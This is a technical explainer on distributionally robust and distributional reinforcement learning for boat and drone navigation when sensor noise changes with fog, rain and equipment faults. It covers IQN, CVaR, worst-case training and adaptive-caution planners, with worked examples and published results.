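# Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning for Navigation Under Changing Sensor Noise

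## Background: noisy sensors, value learning and worst-case training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning trains the program for the worst of several plausible sets of conditions rather than for their average. This matters for navigation because robots steer using sensor readings, and the error in those readings, called observation noise, changes with weather, light, sea state and equipment age. A policy (a rule that turns sensor readings into actions) can perform well on average but still fail in fog.

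An unmanned surface vehicle (USV), a boat without a crew, is a simple example of the problem. In *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a simulated USV with Distributionally Robust Implicit Quantile Networks (DRIQN). At each time step, the boat receives its velocity relative to the seafloor, the goal's position relative to the boat, and readings from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It has no chart and no map of the currents. It uses these inputs to choose one of nine actions, which combine three options for speed (slower, same or faster) with three for heading (left, same or right).

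### How conditions change the noise

A LiDAR emits a pulse, times the echo and converts half the round trip into a distance. The echo has to stand out from background noise before the sensor can time it, and fog makes the echo fainter. In uniform fog the power returning from a target at distance $R$ obeys

$$P(R) \propto \frac{\beta}{R^2}\, e^{-2\alpha R},$$

where $\beta$ is the reflectivity of the target and $\alpha$ is the extinction coefficient, a measure of how strongly the air scatters and absorbs the light. The factor of 2 appears because the pulse crosses the fog twice. The densest fog in *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset for testing driving systems, has a visibility of about 50 metres. That works out at an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.06 per metre, if fog dims the laser as much as it dims visible light. About 17% of the light then survives the trip to a target 15 metres away and back,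 and under 3% survives the trip to one at 30 metres. The fog also sends back an echo of its own. Where that echo is stronger than the target's, the simulator behind *FogDrive* replaces the true point with a nearer, false one.

Laboratory measurements show the same pattern. In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020) filled a 30-metre chamber with artificial fog until visibility fell to about 10 metres, then recorded a commercial LiDAR's readings as the fog cleared. One beam pointed at a dark board 15 metres away. Its readings started far below 15 metres, rose as the fog thinned, and became correct only when visibility reached 77 metres. Traffic signs at the same distance, which reflect far more light, were already fully visible to the sensor at a visibility of 15 metres. The errors on the dark board were therefore biased toward short distances. Averaging many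 readings cancels noise that is as often too high as too low, but it does not remove a bias like this one, which a boat would detect as an obstacle close ahead.

Rain and snow also produce false points. According to *IDSOR* (2026), a method for cleaning LiDAR data, these points are densest near the sensor, become sparser with distance and stop at about 10 to 20 metres. In the climate-chamber recordings of *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019), the number of false points correlated with visibility and rainfall rate, but heavier rain did not always produce more of them.

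*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists strong light and reflections from the water surface, along with rain, snow and haze, as sources of LiDAR interference. Every sensor it compares has weaknesses; cameras suffer from glare and darkness, and marine radar from echoes off the waves. In *Are We Ready for Unmanned Surface Vehicles in Inland Waterways?* (2021), two standard programs that use LiDAR data from a real boat to build a map and locate the boat both performed worse on recordings from rain and fog. Those were separate recordings, so they may have differed in more than weather, but the drop in performance is consistent with the chamber experiments.

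Degraded sensing has also figured in road crashes. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, and its later summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* gives sun glare and fog as examples of conditions that blinded the cameras. The alleged defect is that the software failed to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver. Worst-case training instead aims for a single policy that copes with every condition in a chosen set, so the vehicle does not have to identify its current condition first.

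### Constant, state-dependent and trip-dependent noise

Let $s$ be the true state of the boat and its surroundings, $h(s)$ the reading a perfect sensor would give, and $\varepsilon$ the error. The observation is then $o = h(s) + \varepsilon$. The error can behave in three ways.

1. Constant noise has the same spread $\sigma$ everywhere and on every trip.
2. State-dependent noise has a spread $\sigma(s)$ that changes as the boat moves, for example because a target is farther away or darker.
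3. Trip-dependent noise has a spread $\sigma_c$, where $c$ is a noise condition such as fog or a failing sensor. The condition stays the same throughout one trip and may differ on the next.

Statisticians call noise heteroscedastic when its size depends on the state or the surroundings, as it does for both $\sigma(s)$ and $\sigma_c$. These symbols describe only the spread of the errors, but fog can also shift the average error, as the dark board shows.

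Real fog produces both state-dependent and trip-dependent noise. Li and colleagues fitted a model to their data that predicts the minimum visibility needed for a correct reading. For the least reflective surfaces, this was about 80 metres for a target 10 metres away and about 135 metres for one 25 metres away. At a given fog density, the error therefore depends on the target's distance and material, and this relation changes with the density.

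The difference affects learning because a boat meets state-dependent noise on every trip, so any large sample of its experience contains near and far targets, bright and dark ones. With trip-dependent noise, entire voyages are clear or foggy, and a rare condition may make up a small part of the record. Zhang and colleagues build their method around this second kind of noise. They assume that the noise pattern holds steady within an episode (one attempt to reach the goal) because the boat stays in much the same surroundings. This is plausible for short trips, but a fog bank, a squall or a sensor that fails midway would break the assumption.

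### Value learning

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't change the probabilities of what comes next.

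In DRIQN's task the boat loses 1 point per step, gains points in proportion to its progress towards the goal, loses 50 for a collision and gains 100 on arrival. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from some moment on:

$$Z_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the boat takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best policy could steer simply by taking the action with the highest value. Q-learning estimates that function from experience. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it computes the temporal-difference error, or TD error,

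$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

and moves the old estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the new evidence:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\delta.$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the current value estimate for an action is 38. The action brings the boat half a metre closer to the goal, for a reward of $-1 + 0.5 = -0.5$, and the best action in the next state has a value of 40. The TD error is $-0.5 + 39.6 - 38 = 1.1$, and the estimate rises to 38.11. If fog instead causes a false echo just ahead of the boat, the next state looks dangerous and its best value appears to be 20. The TD error becomes $-18.7$ and the estimate drops to 36.13, even though the action was good. Noise can affect the calculation through the sensor readings both before and after the action.

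A boat's sensors never give it access to its true state. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this with a set of observations and an observation model, which gives the probability of each sensor reading given the true state. Zhang and colleagues use a perturbed version. The sensors' limited range first reduces the state $s_t$ to an observation $o_t$, natural disturbances then corrupt it into $\nu(o_t)$, and the policy acts on the corrupted reading. To keep using Q-learning, they include the noise in the transition kernel and treat the noisy reading as the state. This substitution is exact only if the reading contains all the information relevant to the next step. Two different positions can produce the same foggy scan, and a learner that has only the scan must assign both positions the same value.

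LiDAR ranges vary continuously, so no table could hold a Q-value for every reading. Instead, a neural network with parameters $\theta$ estimates the values, and training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce a loss computed from the TD errors. The agent stores each transition (observation, action, reward, next observation) in a replay buffer and trains on random batches drawn from it. This lets the agent reuse old experience and avoid training on batches of consecutive steps, which are too similar to one another. A buffer that spans many trips contains transitions from different noise conditions. The transitions recorded under one condition form a noise group, and with uniform sampling each group influences the loss in proportion to its share of the buffer.

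### Training for the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) changes those proportions. Write $\ell(\theta; T)$ for the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on a transition $T$, and let $\mathcal{Q}$ be a set of probability distributions over transitions, known as the ambiguity set. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim q}\big[\ell(\theta; T)\big].$$

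The inner maximum is the highest expected loss over the distributions in $\mathcal{Q}$ for given parameters. The outer minimum is taken over the parameters, to make this worst-case loss as small as possible. The choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ is separate; in DRIQN, it contains one distribution for each noise group.

The choice of objective can change which network training selects. Suppose 90% of the buffer comes from clear weather and 10% from fog. One network has a loss of 1 in clear weather and 6 in fog, for an average of 1.5. Another has losses of 2 and 3, for an average of 2.1. Average-case training selects the first network because fog is rare. DRO compares their worst losses, 6 and 3, and selects the second, even though its loss in clear weather is twice as high.

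Domain randomisation, which Tobin and colleagues introduced to robotics in 2017, trains a policy on simulations with randomly varied settings. It normally still minimises the average loss over those settings, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it does not directly control the worst case. Defences against a deliberate attacker assume an opponent who picks the most damaging disturbance, often separately for each reading, whereas the DRO adversary is a mathematical device that can only choose among the distributions in $\mathcal{Q}$. Because fog is not chosen to cause harm, a policy trained against a deliberate attacker may be more cautious than the weather requires. DRO, however, does not protect against conditions that no distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ resembles.

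In this setting, DRO minimises a prediction loss rather than a collision rate. Better value estimates in fog should lead to better steering in fog, but the formula does not guarantee this, and only navigation tests can show whether it happens.

DRIQN combines distributional reinforcement learning with distributionally robust training, which are different methods despite their similar names. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole distribution of the return instead of its mean, so an agent can tell a safe action from a gamble with the same average. Implicit quantile networks (IQN) do this, and a cautious agent can use their output to focus on the worst outcomes, for instance through conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of a given worst fraction of returns. Distributionally robust methods deal with changes in the distribution that generates the data. A distributional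 agent may still have no protection against a change in noise if it trains on the plain average over its replay buffer, while a robust agent may predict only mean returns.

### From robust decision processes to DRIQN

Worst-case training for sequential decisions took its modern form in 2005, when Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published work on robust Markov decision processes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's robust value as its lowest value over a set of transition kernels around a nominal one. The aim is to find the policy with the highest robust value. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues brought neural networks to large-scale value learning in 2015, and Dabney and colleagues followed with IQN in 2018. Shen and colleagues developed a fast form of DRO for deep learning in 2022, Lin, McConnell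 and Englot applied distributional reinforcement learning to USV navigation in 2023, and Ramesh and colleagues extended distributionally robust reinforcement learning to large state spaces in 2024. DRIQN, published in December 2025, combines IQN with the DRO technique of Shen and colleagues. Unlike a robust Markov decision process, which takes the worst case over the return, DRIQN takes it over the training loss of the noise groups, so guarantees proved for robust decision processes do not automatically apply to it.

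## Learning return distributions from noisy observations

Let $x$ be the noisy reading that the boat receives before it acts and $x'$ the one it receives afterwards. In value learning, sensor noise affects the choice of the action $a$, the prediction $Q(x,a)$, and the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a')$ towards which training moves that prediction. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the reward $r$ depends on the true state, so noise does not alter it directly.

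A network that minimises the squared TD error predicts the average target for each sensor reading. This average weights each state by how often it produced that reading in the buffer. Fog changes these proportions and therefore the correct value of the reading, but the network's prediction stays the same.

Noise in $x'$ shifts the target, for example when a false echo makes a safe position look dangerous. The maximum in the target also adds an upward bias whenever the value estimates contain errors. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The larger estimate is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so its average is 0.5. Q-learning passes this overestimate back to the values of earlier readings.

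The boat also acts on $x$, and this changes its behaviour even if its policy stays fixed. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, describe the effect with a "merged" policy. If $N(v \mid s)$ is the observation model, the probability of reading $v$ in true state $s$, then a policy $\pi$ that acts on noisy readings behaves like

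$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \sum_{v} N(v \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid v).$$

If a boat stops for every obstacle it detects but its sensor misses 30% of obstacles, its merged policy runs into 30% of them. The buffer stores the merged policy's experience, so noise also affects which situations the data cover.

### Why the targets scatter unevenly

Some TD targets are much noisier than others, even where the rewards are perfectly predictable. Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the target as the best achievable value of the action plus an error:

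$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \big(r - \mathbb{E}[R(s,a)]\big) + \gamma\Big(Q^{\pi}(s',a') - \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]\Big),$$

where $Q^*$ is the Q-function of the best policy. With deterministic rewards the first bracket is zero. The second still varies, because the same action can lead to next states with different values. Suppose that every likely next state in open water is worth 40. The targets there hardly scatter. Beside a whirlpool the next state may be worth 40 or −20 with equal chance, and the targets scatter by about 30 points around their mean. The two steps can earn exactly the same reward.

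Nikolov and colleagues add that partial observation also makes targets heteroscedastic, because different states can look alike. Sensor noise makes more states look alike, so the targets scatter more widely in bad weather. The paper also shows that a target's error depends on the policy used to compute it, which keeps changing during training. This is true even in a deterministic environment, where the error is a systematic gap between the current policy and the best one.

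Their experiments tested exploration in Atari games without faulty sensors, but the decomposition also applies to the boat. No network can remove the irreducible part of the TD loss, and the size of this part differs between noise groups. This difference matters when training focuses on the group with the largest loss.

### An example with clear weather and fog

A boat has to go ahead or wait. An obstacle is near or far with equal probability, and a sensor reports either "obstacle" or "clear". The sensor is wrong with probability $e$, whether the obstacle is near or far. Going ahead gives a reward of 10 if the obstacle is far and −50 if it is near. Waiting gives a reward of 0.

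After a "clear" reading, the chance that the obstacle is in fact near is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 e}{\tfrac12 e + \tfrac12 (1-e)} = e,$$

so going ahead is worth $10(1-e) - 50e = 10 - 60e$. It pays as long as the sensor errs less than once in six readings. In clear weather, with $e = 0.1$, going ahead is worth +4. In fog, with $e = 0.3$, it is worth −8. After an "obstacle" reading the value is $60e - 50$, far below zero in both kinds of weather, and the boat should always wait.

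Suppose that 80% of the data come from clear weather. The sensor reports "clear" half the time in either weather, so 80% of the "clear" readings also come from clear weather. Their pooled value is $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times (-8) = 1.6$. An agent that learns only this number goes ahead after every "clear" reading, including those in fog.

| Rule after a "clear" reading | Value in clear weather | Value in fog | Average |
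|---|---|---|---|
| Always go ahead (pooled agent) | +4 | −8 | +1.6 |
| Always wait (worst-case choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go ahead only in clear weather | +4 | 0 | +3.2 |

An agent that maximises its worst value over the two kinds of weather always waits, because going ahead with any probability $p > 0$ would lower its value in fog to $-8p$. Always waiting lowers its value by 1.6 points on average, and in clear weather the boat gives up 4 points on every "clear" reading.

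An agent that can infer the weather does better than both. A single reading does not reveal the weather, because a "clear" reading is equally common in both conditions. But if errors are independent, two readings of the same obstacle disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is 18% in clear weather and 42% in fog, so a boat that remembers its recent readings could work out which condition it is in. The scatter of the many beams in a real LiDAR scan may also reveal fog, so the conflict between average and worst case is probably milder at sea than in this example.

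### How an implicit quantile network learns

Going ahead usually returns 10 and sometimes returns −50, which the mean of +1.6 does not show. A distributional agent keeps this information as quantiles. The quantile of a return at level $\tau$ is the value below which the return falls with probability $\tau$. In the pooled data, going ahead after a "clear" reading leads to a collision 14% of the time, so the quantile is −50 at levels below 0.14 and 10 at levels above it.

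*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) trains a network $Z_\tau(x,a)$ that takes a reading $x$ and a quantile level $\tau$ and outputs that quantile of the return for every action $a$. The network computes 64 cosines of multiples of $\tau$, passes them through a small layer, and multiplies the result element by element with the features extracted from the reading. Because $\tau$ is an input, one network covers every level between 0 and 1.

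A training update on one transition $(x, a, r, x')$ works as follows.

1. Draw $N$ levels $\tau_i$ for the prediction and $N'$ levels $\tau'_j$ for the target, all uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Find the action $a^*$ with the highest average predicted return at $x'$.
3. Compute a TD error for every pair of levels:

$$\delta_{ij} = r + \gamma Z_{\tau'_j}(x', a^*) - Z_{\tau_i}(x, a).$$

4. Put each error through the quantile Huber loss, add up the results over all pairs of $i$ and $j$, and divide by $N'$:

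$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IQN}} = \frac{1}{N'} \sum_{i,\,j} \rho^{\kappa}_{\tau_i}(\delta_{ij}), \qquad \rho^{\kappa}_{\tau}(\delta) = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{\delta < 0\}\big|\, \frac{L_\kappa(\delta)}{\kappa},$$

$$L_\kappa(\delta) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 \delta^2 & \text{if } |\delta| \le \kappa, \\ \kappa\big(|\delta| - \tfrac12 \kappa\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McConnell and Englot, 2023) uses eight levels on each side for its boat, so one transition yields 64 errors.

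The factor $|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{\delta<0\}|$ turns the predictions into quantiles. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$, a target 5 points above the prediction contributes $0.1 \times 4.5 = 0.45$ to the loss, while a target 5 points below contributes $0.9 \times 4.5 = 4.05$. Training therefore lowers the prediction until only about one target in ten lies below it, where the upward and downward gradients cancel. The Huber function $L_\kappa$ grows linearly once an error exceeds $\kappa$, so an enormous error produces no larger a gradient than one of size $\kappa$, which limits the effect of a single false echo.

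To act, the agent draws $K$ quantile levels, averages the predicted quantiles at those levels for each action, and takes the action with the highest average. Dabney and colleagues used $K = 32$.

In 2018 their agent reached a median score of 218% of human performance on 57 Atari games, against 79% for DQN. Even with $N = N' = 1$, where each transition produces a single error, as in DQN, it scored about three times as high as DQN on six of the games, so the larger number of error terms cannot fully explain the improvement.

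The predicted distribution covers the randomness of outcomes, which Dabney and colleagues call intrinsic uncertainty, but not uncertainty about the accuracy of the network's estimates. In the example, the pooled network predicts a 14% chance of collision, which is correct for the mixture of clear and foggy weather. The true chance is 10% in clear weather and 30% in fog, but none of the network's outputs shows this difference.

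### Training stability under noisy states

A distributional agent might cope better with noise during training even if it does not recognise fog. Sun and colleagues studied this in 2021 using a state-noisy Markov decision process, in which noise replaces the true state $s$ with a reading $v(s)$ but does not affect the vehicle's motion. They proved that the updates for evaluating a fixed policy converge in this setting if the values are stored in a table. The result holds both for agents that learn mean values and for agents that learn whole distributions, so it gives neither an advantage.

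They argue for distributional agents by comparing gradients. With a squared loss and a linear value estimate, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input features is proportional to the TD error, and a large enough sensor error can make it arbitrarily large. They compare this with the loss of C51, a distributional agent that divides the range of returns into $k$ bins and predicts a probability for each. If each bin's weight vector has length at most $l$, the size of the gradient cannot exceed $kl$, however strong the noise.

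The proof does not cover IQN, which has no bins. IQN's quantile Huber loss also has a bounded slope with respect to the network's output, which suggests a similar benefit. But so does the ordinary Huber loss, which can replace the squared loss in DQN. The argument therefore supports using losses with bounded slopes at least as much as predicting distributions.

Sun and colleagues trained agents under noise and divided each final score by the score of the same agent trained without noise. They compared DQN with C51 and with QR-DQN, a forerunner of IQN that predicts a fixed set of quantiles. The random noise was Gaussian, and the adversarial noise came from an algorithm that searched for harmful changes to the reading within a size limit. The table gives some results for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and for the Atari game Breakout.

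| Task and noise | DQN | QR-DQN | C51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, random, standard deviation 0.1 | 28.6% | 43.4% | 47.3% |
| CartPole, adversarial, limit 0.05 | 34.8% | 26.0% | 75.6% |
| Breakout, random, standard deviation 0.05 | about 0% | 73.1% | 88.7% |
| Breakout, adversarial, limit 0.001 | about 0% | 132.6% | 6.3% |

Both distributional agents kept more of their score than DQN under random noise, which resembles the effects of weather more closely than adversarial noise does. The adversarial results are less consistent. QR-DQN did worse than DQN on CartPole, and C51 nearly collapsed on Breakout, where QR-DQN scored higher than it had without noise. In a simulated humanoid stand-up task, a standard agent and its C51 version were almost level at the smaller noise limit, with 92.1% and 91.8%.

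The Atari figures come from three training runs per agent, compared with 200 for CartPole. Sun and colleagues did not test IQN, and they kept the kind and strength of noise constant within each run. Their study is therefore fair evidence that distributional training tolerates a constant level of random noise, but they did not test training on a replay buffer containing observations from both clear weather and fog.

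### Conditional value at risk

Quantiles also let an agent choose how much weight to give to bad outcomes. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, so at $\alpha = 100\%$ it equals the ordinary mean. Suppose an action returns −50 with probability 0.1 and 20 otherwise. Its mean is $0.1 \times (-50) + 0.9 \times 20 = 13$. At $\alpha = 20\%$, half of the worst outcomes are −50 and half are 20, so CVaR is $(-50 + 20)/2 = -15$. An agent that maximises the mean prefers this action to a certain return of 5, but one that maximises CVaR at 20% takes the certain 5. At $\alpha = 50\%$ the action's CVaR is 6, so an agent that maximises CVaR at that level chooses the action over the certain 5.

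IQN makes the calculation easy. The agent draws quantile levels uniformly from 0 to $\alpha$ instead of from 0 to 1, averages the quantiles as before, and needs no retraining. Dabney and colleagues trained agents with this rule at $\alpha = 0.1$ on six Atari games. These agents did clearly better than the risk-neutral agent on two games and somewhat worse on two others, so caution did not help consistently even on these games.

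CVaR is itself a worst case. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use an equivalent definition, which for returns reads

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi} \; \mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \;\; \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

An imaginary adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a weight $\xi$ of at most $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. At $\alpha = 20\%$, the largest weight is 5. The adversary raises the probability of a return of −50 from 0.1 to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the return of 20. The mean is then −15, as before.

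Chow and colleagues extend this to a whole trip. The adversary can multiply the transition probabilities at every step, as long as the product of the multipliers along any trip is at most $1/\alpha$. The worst expected return under that limit equals the CVaR of the trip's return. If the limit is 5, an adversary that makes one unlucky gust five times as likely cannot change any later probabilities on that trip. Chow and colleagues therefore present CVaR as a single framework for risk and for errors in the model.

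Computing the best policy for CVaR is harder than first thought. An earlier algorithm tracks the adversary's remaining budget as the trip proceeds. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, report that Hau and colleagues found counterexamples in 2023 where this algorithm returns a suboptimal policy. The equivalence between CVaR and a budgeted adversary does not depend on the algorithm. Godbout and Durand also construct a decision process in which no single budget-tracking policy is best at every risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level that matters.

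### Bad luck and a wrong noise model

If CVaR already guards against model error, a boat might not need a separate defence against changing noise. The fog example shows when that works. An agent trained only in clear weather predicts that going ahead after a "clear" reading has a 10% chance of returning −50 and a 90% chance of returning 10. At $\alpha = 1/3$ the adversary can triple the chance of collision to 30%, so the CVaR of going ahead is −8, the same as its value in fog. The agent would therefore wait in fog despite never having trained in it, but it would also wait in clear weather.

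The match depends on a lucky choice of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the adversary can raise the chance of collision only to about 14%. Going ahead then has a CVaR of +1.4, so the agent goes ahead in fog. The right $\alpha$ can't be chosen from the clear-weather data, because it depends on how much worse the sensor becomes in fog.

Reweighting also cannot introduce an outcome to which the model gives zero probability because, as Godbout and Durand point out, the weights multiply probabilities. If the sensor never erred in the training data, the network would predict a return of 10 with certainty after a "clear" reading. CVaR would then be 10 at every level, so even the most cautious setting would send the boat ahead in fog.

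Adding a small amount of fog data to the buffer helps little. If 1% of the data come from fog, the pooled chance of collision is 10.2%, and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.7$ is still about +1.3. The worst case over weather conditions is −8 whether fog makes up 20% or 1% of the data, because it is computed from each condition separately, regardless of how common the condition is.

CVaR therefore protects against bad outcomes when the predicted distribution is correct, while distributional robustness protects against errors in that distribution. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) combines them using two separate parameters. The level $\alpha$ sets what share of outcomes counts, starting from the worst, and a radius sets how far the true distribution may lie from the assumed one. With $\alpha = 1$, all outcomes count, and the problem becomes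 an ordinary worst-case expectation.

### Planners that adapt their caution

The boat planner of Lin and colleagues varies $\alpha$ during the trip. DRIQN's task has the same rewards, actions and kinds of sensor. Their LiDAR has a range of 10 metres, and if the nearest obstacle is $d$ metres away, the planner sets

$$\alpha = \min(d/10,\; 1).$$

When an obstacle is 4 metres away, the adaptive boat averages the worst 40% of its predicted returns. With no obstacle in range, it uses the plain mean. The network was trained without risk aversion, and the rule was applied only afterwards. The network's quantiles therefore describe a boat that steers by mean return from the next step onwards, which is not how the adaptive boat steers near obstacles.

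Lin and colleagues tested the planner in simulated squares of water 50 metres across, with 500 random layouts at each of two difficulty levels. In the harder test, with eight whirlpools and ten obstacles, the adaptive agent reached the goal in 81% of trials, compared with 61% for DQN. The adaptive agent's network succeeded in 76% when it used the mean and in 78% at the best fixed level, $\alpha = 0.75$. At $\alpha = 0.25$, its success rate fell to 60% because the boat kept so far from danger that it left the area in 29% of trials.

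Switching from DQN to IQN thus made a much larger difference than the adaptive rule did. With 500 trials, each success rate has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, so the adaptive rule's lead over the best fixed level could be due to chance. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning based Integrated Decision Making and Control*, Lin, Szenher and colleagues (2024) present a later system that outputs continuous thrust commands. They too evaluated their system in simulation.

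In the 2023 tests, currents push the boat off course, but the paper describes no sensor noise. On a real boat, the distance $d$ would come from the LiDAR, so a false echo close ahead would make the boat needlessly cautious. An obstacle hidden from the sensor by fog would leave $\alpha$ at 1, and the boat would be no more cautious when it most needed to be. Zhang and colleagues object that such planners lack explicit safety guarantees when noise varies between conditions, and they later tested the adaptive and greedy rules under noise as baselines for DRIQN.

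Liu, Van Kampen and De Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, built a similar planner for a 27.5-gram drone with four laser range sensors. Its caution depends on the predicted returns instead of on distance. At each step the drone measures how widely the lower half of the distribution spreads below the median:

$$\text{RTV} = \frac{2}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N/2} \big(Z_{\tau_i} - Z_{\tau_{N/2}}\big)^2.$$

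The drone lowers $\alpha$ when the right truncated variance (RTV) rises from one step to the next and raises it when the RTV falls, keeping $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1. During training, each episode used a random $\alpha$ so that the network gained experience at many levels of caution.

In simulated rooms with 12 obstacles, the adaptive drone reached its goal in 70% of trials and collided in 15%. The risk-neutral version of IQN reached it in 57% and collided in 41%. Liu and colleagues also flew the real drone in three rooms, using a motion-capture system to track its position. The adaptive drone completed all 15 flights without a collision, while the risk-neutral one crashed in 5 of 15. A drone with $\alpha$ fixed at a cautious 0.1 also completed all 15 without a collision but took about two to four seconds longer on average in each room, so the benefit of adapting in real flight was speed.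 In a further test, every version got stuck in the corner of a U-shaped obstacle.

The lasers in the training simulator had Gaussian noise with a constant standard deviation of 0.01. A change in that noise may not affect RTV, because the network computes the spread from its current reading and what it learned in training. In the fog example, the pooled network predicts the same returns after a "clear" reading in either weather, so RTV is also the same and the drone would have no reason to slow down in fog.

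*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) tested both adaptive rules again on ordinary IQN agents in simulation and found little benefit from either. In the hardest boat setting, with three sets of 50 layouts, the distance rule succeeded in 74.0% of trials, the plain mean in 73.3% and the RTV rule in 65.3%. In the indoor drone task, a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5 succeeded in 70.2% of trials, the RTV rule in 68.7% and the distance rule in 63.3%.

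Their own agent, PAIQN, replaces CVaR with a worst case over the weights of 64 predicted quantiles:

$$Q_\rho(x,a) = \min_{w} \sum_{k=1}^{64} w_k Z_{\tau_k}(x,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{64} w_k \log(64\, w_k) \le \rho,$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The constraint limits their Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. CVaR discards every quantile above $\alpha$, but here the weights fall off smoothly as the predicted return rises. The boat's setting, $\rho = 0.005$, is mild. For the gamble between −50 and 20, it lowers the value from 13 to about 10.8, compared with −15 for CVaR at 20%. PAIQN also trains differently from IQN, with random quantile weights that influence its choice of actions early on and then fade out.

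In the hardest boat setting, PAIQN succeeded in 86.7% of trials with the robust rule and 82.7% with the plain mean, while ordinary IQN with the mean succeeded in 73.3%. The new training therefore accounts for more of the gain than the robust rule does. In the drone task, the robust rule raised the success rate only from 84.0% to 84.3%, and PAIQN's collision rate of 7.0% was slightly higher than the 6.2% of the best fixed IQN. The tests again included unseen currents and obstacles but no change in sensor noise. PAIQN's worst case only reweights returns that the network already predicts, so after training with an error-free sensor, the boat would still go straight ahead in fog if the sensor read "clear".

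## Choosing the distributions to guard against

A robust method protects only against the distributions in its ambiguity set. Let $q^*$ be the distribution of transitions that the boat meets at sea. If the set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains $q^*$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{T \sim q^*}\big[\ell(\theta; T)\big] \;\le\; \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim q}\big[\ell(\theta; T)\big],$$

and the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the loss at sea. If $\mathcal{Q}$ does not contain $q^*$, the loss at sea can exceed that limit by any amount. A larger set covers more conditions, but a policy that prepares for more of them usually earns less on an ordinary day.

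Most of the theory places the set of distributions around a model of how the vehicle moves. For sensor noise, the designer needs a set of observation models or, as in DRIQN, a list of conditions from which they already have data.

### Balls around a transition model

In a robust Markov decision process, the nominal kernel $P_0$ is the designer's best estimate of how the vehicle moves. For each state and action, the ambiguity set contains every distribution over next states within a radius $\rho$ of the nominal one:

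$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}(\rho) = \big\{\, p : D\big(p,\, P_0(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \rho \,\big\},$$

where $D$ measures how much two distributions differ. The robust Bellman equation then defines the value of an action by its worst case within this ball:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}(\rho)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

At $\rho = 0$ the ball contains only the nominal distribution, and the equation becomes the ordinary one behind Q-learning.

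The equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the choice of $p$ for one state and action places no limit on the choice for any other. Finding the worst case over a whole trip then splits into one small problem per state and action. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the assumption with two unknown probabilities. The set is rectangular if each can take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, but not if the second depends on the first.

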